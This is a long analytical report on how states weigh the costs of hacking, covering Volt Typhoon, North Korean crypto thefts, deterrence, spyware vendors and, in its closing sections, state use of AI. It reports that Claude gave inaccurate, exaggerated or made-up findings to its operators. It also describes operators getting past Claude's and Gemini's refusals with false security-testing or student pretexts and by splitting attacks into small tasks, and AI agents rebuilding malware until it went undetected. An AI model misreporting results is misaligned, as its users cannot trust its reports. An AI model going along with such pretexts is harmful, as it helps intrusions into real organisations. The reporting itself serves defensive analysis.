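Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft publicly described in May 2023, uses very little malware. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

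The group typically got in through an internet-facing device, often by exploiting a known flaw and sometimes a zero-day. It then obtained an administrator's password and worked with the tools already on the machines, which security specialists call "living off the land". For example, it used a standard Windows database utility to copy the file that holds a network's password data. It also sent its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers, so that connections seemed to come from ordinary American addresses.

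Intruders probably use built-in tools mainly to avoid detection, although the tools are also free. An intruder's administrative commands look much like the thousands that real administrators type, so they are harder to spot than malware. The group also put a lot of work into studying each victim's staff, equipment and normal working habits beforehand. An operation that uses cheap software can therefore still be expensive because of the skilled labour it requires.

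Volt Typhoon is weak evidence that states economise, because a team with unlimited money that wanted to stay hidden for years would have made many of the same choices. It better supports LeMay and colleagues' simulation, in which the nation-state attacker gave far more weight to avoiding detection than to cost.

### North Korea steals for revenue

The claim that states need no financial gain is harder to apply to North Korea, because much of its hacking is meant to bring in money. Its main target is cryptocurrency, digital money that people can transfer without a bank. On about 29 October 2026, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts the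 sum at 22% of the country's 2025 gross domestic product.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* counts 100 thefts since 2017. North Korea took $7.4 billion of the $12.8 billion in 2026, which was 85% of the value hackers stole from the cryptocurrency industry worldwide that year, up to the end of October. Chainalysis, a rival firm, puts the share at nearly 89%. Without the Binance theft, North Korea's total for 2026 would have been about $1 billion, so one theft can account for most of what it steals in a year. In 2025 it stole just over $2 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*, and about $1.5 billion of that came from one exchange, Bybit.

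Neither of these record thefts is known to have started with an expensive exploit. The Bybit theft began with the compromised laptop of a software developer at one of the exchange's suppliers, according to Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance also blamed a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, the year of the Bybit theft. The hackers may have used zero-days that nobody found, but they evidently did not need many.

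Their staff are a larger investment. Lee describes a programme that selects students with an early aptitude for mathematics and science and trains them in cyberwarfare for three to five years. The state pays for this once, whether or not any particular theft succeeds.

Herley's profit condition applies to these thefts, but they can meet it even when each attempt is expensive. The five largest account for $9.1 billion of TRM's total, so the other 95 brought in an average of about $39 million each. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and brought in that much, the programme would break even at a cost of $390,000 per attempt. That success rate is invented, and the calculation ignores laundering, but a fake job interview ought to cost far less than $390,000. A defence that made each attempt ten times as expensive might still leave the programme comfortably in profit.

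Defenders can do more by reducing what the thieves keep. Much of the Binance money was in stablecoins, digital currencies tied to an ordinary currency such as the dollar, whose issuers can usually freeze them. Stablecoin issuers and the security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, froze nearly $2.7 billion, or about 42% of the total. The attackers still hold $2.4 billion, more than they stole in all of 2025, in assets that have no issuer to freeze them. They also have to launder this money, and *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes thousands of apparently automated transactions intended to hide where it came from. A thief with a stolen bank password also has trouble cashing out, but these attackers would make a fortune even if they cashed out only part of what they stole.

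The profit condition also fits a state less exactly than it fits a criminal. Sanctions make foreign currency scarce in North Korea, so a stolen dollar may be worth more to the government than the same amount of spending at home. The government might therefore continue thefts that an ordinary gang would find unprofitable. If theft became unprofitable even for the government, it could reassign its trained hackers to espionage. Making theft unprofitable would then protect exchanges without necessarily reducing the number of state intrusions.

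### What the records miss

All these records cover only intrusions that somebody noticed, investigated and reported publicly. A careful team with a fresh zero-day is more likely to escape notice than a noisy one, so the records probably understate how often states use expensive tools.

The Trento figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Of the 352 campaigns, 43 (12%) used an unpublished flaw. If such campaigns were only a third as likely to come to light as the others, their true share would be about 29%. They would be the majority only if they were less than a seventh as likely to come to light. That is possible for a few very skilled agencies, but seems less likely for all 86 groups together.

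After its first review of each year, Google raised its count of zero-days for 2023 from 97 to 100 and for 2024 from 75 to 78. These corrections are small, but they include only the flaws that somebody eventually found. Charrier and colleagues warn that the 14 zero-days they recorded in edge devices in 2025 probably understate the true number, because the devices are hard to monitor.

Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, towards attacks that exploit software flaws. Security companies have good reason to publish a new zero-day because it is news, while a routine wave of phishing emails may never be reported. The Trento team also searched for each group's name together with "CVE", the prefix of the identifiers given to known flaws, which favoured campaigns that exploited software. Even so, more than half of the campaigns they found involved no known flaw.

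Large cryptocurrency thefts are harder to hide than espionage, because the victim notices the missing money and the transfers are on public ledgers. The totals for North Korea are therefore more complete than any count of espionage, although they may still miss some activity, and analysts can blame the wrong thief. Chainalysis found 74% fewer known North Korean attacks in 2025 than the year before, but PC Gamer quotes its warning that these might be "only the most visible portion".

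### The cheapest adequate tool

A common summary of this evidence is that states use the cheapest tool that works. This fits most of the recorded campaigns, Joyce's account of corporate networks, and North Korea's record thefts. It also explains why groups keep using flaws for years after they are published. An attacker who didn't care about cost would have little reason to send a ministry a two-year-old exploit that a routine update would have blocked.

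The summary is less accurate if "cheapest" refers only to money. Volt Typhoon spends years of skilled labour to avoid detection, and Chinese groups use valuable zero-days on routers because nobody monitors these devices. Both choices make sense if the attackers also consider the risk of losing access or exposing a tool. Raising only their financial costs will do little to change either choice.

States also pay for expensive tools when the cheap ones won't work. Stuxnet's four zero-days are the famous example, and exploits for well-protected phones are a more common one. If an agency needs the messages on a particular phone and the owner doesn't fall for deceptive links, an exploit that chains several flaws may be the cheapest tool that works.

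This reasoning risks being circular, because almost any choice looks like the cheapest adequate tool if we decide afterwards what was adequate. A better test is what attackers do when a defence blocks a cheap method. In Google's data, some appear to switch from attacking browsers to attacking operating systems, or from using one flaw to chaining three. The data are much less informative about attackers who give up, because attacks that never happen aren't counted.

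## What happened when states and their suppliers came under pressure

When attacks suddenly become harder, riskier or more expensive for a state, researchers can compare its activity before and after to see whether it gives any up. Since 2014 the United States has charged foreign officers with hacking, threatened China with sanctions and blacklisted a leading spyware company, and Apple has made iPhones harder to break into. These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because other things changed at the same time and investigators saw only part of what the attackers did.

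### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) defines deterrence as dissuading people from an act by making them believe that its costs to them will exceed its benefits. This resembles Herley's condition for criminals, but the costs and benefits can be of any kind, and deterrence depends on what the attacker believes about them.

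Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail or to achieve little. Patches and filters do this, as do spare generators that keep power on after an attack on the grid. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences afterwards, such as sanctions or retaliation. A government usually has to know who attacked before it can punish anyone, whereas a patch works against any attacker. Nye mentions one punishment that works even if nobody identifies the attacker. If the victim publishes the attacker's code and software makers patch the flaws, the attacker loses its zero-days.

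Nye adds two restraints, entanglement and norms, that stricter theorists would not call deterrence. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker. For example, a Chinese attack on the American power grid would damage an economy on which China's own growth depends. Norms restrain states because a state that breaks a widely shared rule loses standing with others. Neither is likely to restrain North Korea much, since it trades little and has good relations with few states.

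Nye thinks denial can deter because attackers have limited time and resources, and a good defence uses them up. But he expects at least some teams from a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences. Russia's war in Ukraine suggests another limit, which is that a government at war may keep attacking even when the results disappoint it. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) reports that Russia's hacking campaign there has been large and persistent, although it has not had the strategic effects Moscow expected.

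### The agreement between the United States and China

For years the United States complained that Chinese state hackers stole trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies. In May 2014 it charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with such thefts. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and that summer newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. On 25 September 2015, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

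The main evidence of what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye identified 262 networks that these groups had broken into, 182 of them in the United States. Active break-ins peaked at just over 70 a month in September 2013, according to MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks*. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that there were still more than 70 in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016.

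FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused it. American pressure could have caused it, because the United States charged the PLA officers in May 2014. Activity dropped again before Xi's visit in September 2015, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

FireEye's monthly chart must count each break-in again in every month it remained active, because four months at 70 would already add up to more than 262. If a victim expels an intruder after two months instead of twelve, the chart loses ten entries, though the number of break-ins is the same. Part of the fall may therefore reflect victims who found intruders sooner. The drop in the number of groups is also less dramatic than it looks. FireEye tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013 and reported 13 after the agreement, but the 13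 include only groups that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Others were active in Russia and the rest of Asia.

Better hiding could also explain some of the decline, because FireEye could count only what its staff and products detected. After a report in late 2014 exposed a tool that one group relied on, the group switched to replacements, some of which were harder to detect.

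China was also reorganising its hackers. Since 2012, Xi had been cracking down on officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which could have included hacking for private clients. The major reform of the PLA's hacking units came on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline, although preparations may have disrupted work earlier. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, without estimating how much each contributed.

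If American pressure was the main cause of the decline, attacks on American victims should have fallen more than attacks on others. One group fits this pattern, as it appears to have stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but later compromised organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. Another kept attacking chemical companies in the United States, Germany and Japan with the same tools throughout. FireEye's monthly chart combines all countries, so it does not show which group was more typical.

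The restraint did not last. According to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), researchers began to report more Chinese theft of trade secrets in late 2017 and early 2018. Some attributed the increase to work moving from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security. In December 2018, the United States charged two people linked to the ministry over a campaign against companies that run computer systems for hundreds of other businesses, and accused China of breaking the agreement. Twelve allies publicly condemned China's behaviour. The alleged campaign ran from 2006 to 2018, so neither the threats nor the agreement had ended it.

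The best-established result of American pressure is a change in China's stated position. China had refused to treat commercial espionage as different from other spying, but Xi publicly accepted the distinction in 2015. Chinese hackers probably also became more selective for two or three years, and the timing suggests that American pressure contributed. However, *Attribution by Indictment*, a legal article, calls the cause of the decline in hacking unclear and early declarations of success premature.

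### Naming and charging hackers

The charges against the PLA officers were the first of many. Hinck and Maurer counted 24 American cases against 93 people between 2013 and 2019 that alleged or suggested a foreign state's involvement in hacking or online influence operations. Only 6% of the accused, five or six people, had been arrested. Hinck and Maurer considered the charges' effect on the states unclear.

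Nine graduate students at Columbia University studied more systematically whether exposure changes what hackers do. *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020) compares the timelines of seven state-linked groups and one criminal gang with the dates of public reports, leaks and charges. The students also interviewed experts who track the groups.

| Group | Linked to | What followed exposure or charges |
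|---|---|---|
| APT1 | China | Took five months to recover from a 2013 report; disappeared after charges in 2014 |
| APT10 | China | Paused for eight to ten weeks after a 2017 report; disappeared after charges in 2018 |
| APT28 | Russia | Paused for about three months after charges in 2018 |
| APT29 | Russia | Carried on, sometimes more actively |
| APT33 | Iran | Carried on |
| APT34 | Iran | Paused for eight to ten weeks after a leak that identified its members |
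| APT38 | North Korea | Carried on after charges in 2018 |
| Cobalt | Organised crime | Carried on |

On 19 February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, published a detailed report on the people, servers and malware of APT1, a PLA group. The group fell quiet for about a month and took 153 days to return to its usual level of activity, partly because it had to rebuild its custom tools. However, FireEye's count for all Chinese groups peaked that September, so the report did not produce a lasting fall in the total.

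APT1 and APT10 disappeared, but their members may have kept hacking. Analysts recognise a group by its tools, servers and habits, so if an agency moves the staff to another team with new tools, the old group vanishes from the records while the same people continue to work. The students thought this had probably happened in both cases.

An agency that pauses for ten weeks still loses about a fifth of a year's work, which matters when it has more targets than trained operators. But the students found that groups that carried on became more skilful, and suspected that repeated exposure had taught these groups to replace their tools continuously. The groups might have improved anyway, since Cobalt improved without showing any sign that exposure had troubled it. Reports on Cobalt usually appeared after it had finished an operation and moved on to new malware, so they compromised little that it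 still needed.

The sample is too small to separate the effect of charges from that of publicity or the country involved. Other evidence also indicates that the effect on Russian groups was temporary. TechTarget cites a 2019 report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found no sign that the indicted state groups, including APT28, were becoming less active.

Charges may have more influence on contractors, who want to travel and do business abroad, than on officers who have to follow orders. Hinck and Maurer give two examples. The Chinese company Boyusec disbanded a month after the United States unsealed charges against three people who worked there. Canada arrested Karim Baratov, a hacker who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts, and sent him to the United States. Officers lose less, but charges can keep them out of countries that would arrest them. This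 matters for operations that require travel, such as a Russian team's 2018 attempt to spy on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in the Netherlands.

Embarrassment can also provoke a state. Russian officers hacked the World Anti-Doping Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, apparently to discredit their investigations. The latter, based in the Netherlands, was investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Britain. Hinck and Maurer conclude that shaming put pressure on Russia, but that Russia responded with more aggressive hacking.

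The evidence on sanctions is thinner still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* describes the findings of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. The European Union had sanctioned only 17 people and four organisations under its cyber regime since 2019. According to Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”*, the taskforce's experts criticised the EU for not adequately tracking whether the targets lost access to money or infrastructure. Without that information, nobody can compare the targets' access before and after sanctions. teiss' *UK and EU cyber sanctions raise pressure on Russian threat actors* reports that the EU and Britain have since announced a first joint package against 24 people and organisations linked to Russian operations. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber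 deterrence in a multipolar world*, found it unclear whether deterrence measures of any kind had meaningfully reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks.

### Pressure on NSO Group

Companies that sell spyware need to profit from it, unlike the governments that buy it. Pressure on a commercial surveillance vendor can therefore work much like pressure on a criminal, even if all its customers are states. For example, in 2021 the US government put NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, on a trade blacklist that restricts its access to American technology. WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, also sued the company.

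WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019. Access Now, a digital rights group, says NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to the devices of more than 1,400 people in 20 countries. A federal court found NSO liable in December 2024. According to PureSource News, a jury awarded about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025, and a judge cut the punitive damages to $4 million that October. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190. That is less than the $5.5 million NSO was to receive from a single sale to Ghana, so a vendor could treat it as a business expense.

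The judge also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which was potentially far more costly. NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. NSO had reason to exaggerate the harm, since it was trying to avoid the order. Still, a vendor has to charge enough to cover the cost of its exploits, and it will struggle to do that without offering access through one of the world's most popular messaging services.

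NSO appealed, and in December 2025 the judge refused to suspend the order during the appeal. On 8 June 2026, WhatsApp (2026) announced that it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt for continuing to target its users. If the accusation is correct, even the threat of closure did not make NSO comply. Defying the order would be a reasonable gamble for a company that expected to fail without WhatsApp anyway.

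If NSO's customers simply moved to other vendors, the pressure would have hurt NSO without protecting many of its targets. The public evidence that they did is indirect. Vendors and their customers still led Google's count of zero-days in 2025, four years after the blacklisting, so demand for the industry's products evidently survived. But the count does not show whether the buyers were former NSO customers, new customers or governments that had used several vendors all along.

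Changing suppliers costs money even when rivals are available. If other vendors charge installation fees like NSO's $500,000, a customer that switches has to pay for set-up again and train its staff on a new system. A poor government might have to wait for next year's budget before switching.

### Harder phones

In 2022, Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting for people who fear targeted spyware. It blocks most types of message attachment and restricts other features that attackers exploit, which removes many of their usual ways in but makes the phone somewhat less convenient to use.

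Apple says it knows of no successful spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Particle.news' *Apple Says No Devices in Lockdown Mode Have Been Hacked* reports that Amnesty International's security lab has found none either, and that the research group Citizen Lab has documented Lockdown Mode blocking attempted attacks with Pegasus and its rival Predator. This is better evidence than Apple's word alone, because people who use Lockdown Mode are unusually likely to ask such labs to examine their phones. But the labs can only find spyware that leaves traces, and the best spyware may leave none.

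Google's researchers also found that some spyware stops trying to infect a phone once it detects Lockdown Mode. The developers may have known that their exploit would fail, or they may have worried that a failed attempt would reveal it. In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, a phone that is likely to expose an exploit lowers the exploit's Stealth, so the attacker does better to save it for another target. The phone's user would be protected under either explanation, but only the second depends on the attacker wanting to use the exploit again.

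In 2025 Apple added Memory Integrity Enforcement to its new iPhones. It labels pieces of memory with secret tags, and the processor stops a program that tries to use a piece with the wrong tag. This makes it harder to exploit memory errors, a common type of flaw in phone software. A failed attempt can also crash the program, which may leave a trace for investigators. Most phones in use in 2025 lacked the protection because it requires recent hardware, so that year's records of attacks provide little evidence about its effect.

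Earlier protections led some attackers to chain several flaws in a single attack. It is harder to tell whether they also gave up on less valuable targets. An attacker who can't read a journalist's messages on a protected phone may read them on a colleague's phone instead, and no public count would show that the first phone's protection caused the switch.

### Threats or constant contact

Some American strategists think deterrence is the wrong approach to most of this activity. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017) argue in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that networks keep states in constant contact, so threatening force and waiting is an unsuitable strategy there. They propose that the United States operate continuously against its rivals to disrupt their work and gain an advantage before an attack succeeds. The US military adopted this approach, called persistent engagement,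 in 2018. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), the theory's main proponents, objected in *Letter to the Editor* to readings that confused it with deterrence.

Persistent engagement includes hacking opponents' networks and publishing their malware. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, uploads samples to VirusTotal, a website where security companies can examine them. Nye would call this a punishment if it destroyed expensive zero-days. Fischerkeller and his colleagues see its main purpose as interrupting the opponent's work, and by that standard it succeeds even if the opponent intends to start again.

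The Columbia study found that several groups paused after exposure, but in most cases exposure did them too little harm to make them stop hacking. A single report stops a group for a few weeks, so a defender who wants a longer pause has to keep publishing. Chinese commercial theft had returned by 2018, which also suggests that threats and promises lose their effect over time.

The best-known success claimed for the strategy is the protection of the 2018 American congressional election. In *Deterrence in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019), a reply to the persistent-engagement school, Nye notes that American officials credited offensive operations with stopping Russian disruption of the vote. But those officials were judging their own operation, and nobody outside can know how much disruption Russia would otherwise have attempted. A success claimed for deterrence in 2016 has the same problem.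 Russian hacking seemed to slow after Obama warned Russia against interfering in that year's election, but critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals.

Nye's best evidence that threats can work below the level of war is China's change of position in 2015. He also points out that major states have not launched the catastrophic attacks feared since the 1990s. Fear of retaliation could explain that, but such attacks may also be too difficult, or states may have had no reason to launch one. The case of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon does not settle whether threats work, because American threats did not keep the group out of American infrastructure, but it was apparently saving any disruption for a crisis or war.

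The two sides largely agree about where deterrence works. Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command, accepted that it works well in armed conflict but said it fails against the large volume of activity below that level, MeriTalk reported. Nye quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's similar view that deterrence "works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else." Nye calls the choice between the two strategies false, because offensive operations can also make threats more believable. The two sides mainly disagree about espionage and political interference, where governments keep most of the evidence secret. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto says deterrence theory has failed to progress largely because researchers lack access to operational data.

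### Which costs moved states

American charges had different effects in different countries. The two Chinese groups in the Columbia study disappeared afterwards, Russia's APT28 paused for a few months, and North Korea's APT38 carried on. These responses match how much each government had to lose. China depended heavily on foreign trade and wanted to appear respectable, Russia had less to lose and sometimes seemed to enjoy the attention, and North Korea was already under severe sanctions. With so few groups, the match could be a coincidence. The Chinese groups may also have disappeared only because China's agencies were large enough to reassign exposed hackers to other teams.

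Exposure has the best-documented effect. Several groups lost weeks or months of work because of it, and their pauses followed the disclosures closely enough to make coincidence unlikely. Threats to trade and reputation had a larger effect on China in 2014 and 2015, but that is a single case, and China's leader had his own reasons to restrain the hackers at the time. Fear of arrest seems to matter mostly to contractors, though the evidence for this is a handful of cases.

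All these pressures changed how or when states hacked, or which teams they used, but no case here shows a government giving up hacking. When one kind of target becomes politically damaging to attack, a government can send the same people after another, as appears to have happened with the Chinese group that moved from American companies to organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan.

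## AI companies' and investigators' reports of state use

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see what customers ask the model to do. If a customer is a state-sponsored team, the company may see parts of the attack that victims never do, such as the choice of targets and the sorting of stolen files. Since November 2025, Anthropic and Google have published several accounts of such misuse. Microsoft and the FBI have described attacks in which state groups combined a free hacking tool with a model of their choice. These reports suggest that states use commercial models when convenient but have other options.

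### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's AI tool for programmers, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

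The operators used Claude as an agent that carried out long series of actions. A human entered a target, and several copies of Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. The humans' main role was to approve moves to the next stage, such as from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at up to several operations per second.

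Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing a client's defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the attack went on so long that it was eventually detected. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and shared its findings with the authorities.

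Two examples in the report show roughly how much labour the group saved. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise roughly 20 to 30 such tasks at once. Even a rich agency would value this saving, since the NSA's GENIE programme had too few operators to make full use of most of its implants.

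The real saving was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which takes up skilled people's time.

Outsiders could check very little of this account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as server addresses, that help other defenders look for the same intruder. It based the 80% to 90% estimate on the speed and volume of activity, but it could see only what passed through Claude. Any time the operators spent preparing or using other tools would lower Claude's share. The group also appears to have handed its access to other teams, whose work Anthropic may not have seen.

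Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. It ends the report by arguing that the abilities attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence, which is a reason to buy Claude. Yet the company disclosed that few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude invented results, neither of which makes its product look more powerful. In a later analysis, Anthropic found that the group had used only about as many techniques as attackers it rated a medium risk. The campaign stood out because it used an agent to link the techniques together. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs, so the group hadn't needed rare exploits.

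### A Russian service and a group in Changsha

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main state case is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and matches to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) reports that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Midnight Blizzard is also known as APT29, one of the groups in the Columbia study that exposure did not stop.

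The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

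The operators used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They set up automated workflows and stepped in mostly to adjust them. In one workflow, which bears directly on the cost of attacks, AI agents checked whether security products could recognise the group's malware and, if any could, altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected.

Normally, an attacker whose malware becomes known has to pay programmers to replace it, which is partly why APT1 took months to recover from exposure in 2013. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", who now have to write new detection rules faster than a machine can evade them. It adds that this is true "at least in theory", and the argument applies mainly to products that recognise particular files. A product that looks for suspicious behaviour may still catch a rebuilt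 program if it behaves as the old one did, for example by copying a whole mailbox at night.

This case has better support than the Chinese one. In July 2026, Microsoft had described part of the operation, an attack on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi, and linked it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Two companies with different evidence therefore pointed to the same group. This time Anthropic also published indicators of compromise.

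The September report also describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage but does not attribute it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 50 organisations and scouted foreign government networks, but concentrated its hands-on work on victims inside China, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence service.

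Whoever they worked for, their search for new flaws matters to any agency that stockpiles exploits. Claude examined the software of network appliances in a continuous loop, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits for them and tested these on copies in a laboratory. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, while the private group in RAND's study collected about 15 exploits a year. Some of the possible zero-days may have turned out to be useless, but if even a quarter led to working exploits, a few students could replace lost exploits at more than twice that group's pace. An agency that could do the same would have less reason to save its exploits for important targets.

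### Google's and Microsoft's changing descriptions

Google can observe how people use its Gemini models, and its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at other companies. In November 2025, Google reported the first malware that called a language model while running, for example to rewrite its own code, but considered the technique to be at an early stage. It also observed state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China trying to use AI for tasks ranging from research to data theft. Some attackers posed as students or researchers to get past Gemini's refusals, much as GTG-1002 posed as security testers.

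Google (2026) reported that by February 2026 attackers were using AI to study their targets and win their trust before sending a malicious message, and were becoming interested in AI agents. It said it had disabled the accounts involved. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 11 May described a shift from early experiments to use on an "industrial scale". Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* adds that groups linked to China and North Korea were by then significantly interested in using AI to find flaws and develop exploits.

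Google's reports then began to cover attackers' use of agents. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that in September the most advanced attackers were just beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Two months later, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

Microsoft's assessments changed in the same direction. Earlier in 2026, it had seen attackers experiment with agents, but not at scale, because the agents were unreliable and risky to use. In October, its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) described North Korean groups at varying stages of AI adoption. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that Microsoft placed three of the most active groups at the top of a four-stage scale, meaning they used AI in every part of their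 work, and placed none at the bottom. Humans still directed all the operations.

Greig reported that the FBI blames one of those three groups, Jade Sleet (also known as TraderTraitor), for the October 2026 theft from Binance. In one week in June 2026, the group posed as recruiters for three fake companies, each with its own website and social media profiles. Another group, Onyx Sleet, produced more than 100 tailored bait documents in August and September. Microsoft concluded that an AI system had very probably written them, because the files' metadata showed that dozens had been created within minutes. Both groups were using methods that North Korean hackers had used for years, but at a lower cost per victim.

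A phrase such as "industrial scale" does not give a rate of growth, and the companies' evidence mixes states with criminals. According to CyberInsider, the main case in Google's September report involved a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large password theft in less than six hours. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that all attackers now use AI "in some capacity". If he is right, knowing that a state group uses AI no longer reveals much about it, and it is more useful to know how much the AI does and whose model it is.

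### Artex

Artex is a program that attacks a network to test its defences. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents choose and run standard security-testing tools to reach it. A Chinese engineer released the code publicly in the summer of 2026 under the name Autumn-27, for authorised testing only. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) identifies him as Li Puhua and dates the release to August, though the FBI says July.

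Artex does not include an AI model, so users must connect one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), Artex works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT as well as Chinese models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the copies of Artex that attackers controlled. The FBI explains that these models are cheap and fairly capable, and have no visible safeguards if the user presents the work as security testing.

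Criminals and state groups began using Artex within weeks. Criminals used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Some intruders gained administrator access less than three hours after choosing a target. On 8 October, after reports of abuse, Li withdrew the code and denied responsibility for any crimes others had committed with it.

The withdrawal did not stop Artex from spreading, because other people had already copied and modified the code, and a commercial version was on sale. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after Li removed the code. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, who may have installed Artex because of the warnings, so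 the number of attackers grew by less than the number of panels.

In late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool to speed up their existing work. One of them, Storm-3358, attacks the financial sector for money, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). At least four of the others are state groups: Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea. US agencies blame Salt Typhoon for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024.

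Microsoft also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for an Artex attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. The FBI's alert of 13 November said that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of ConnectWise's customers, but a copy in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. Some of those attempts may have failed, so the hackers may have reached the data of far fewer customers.

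### Speed at the expense of stealth

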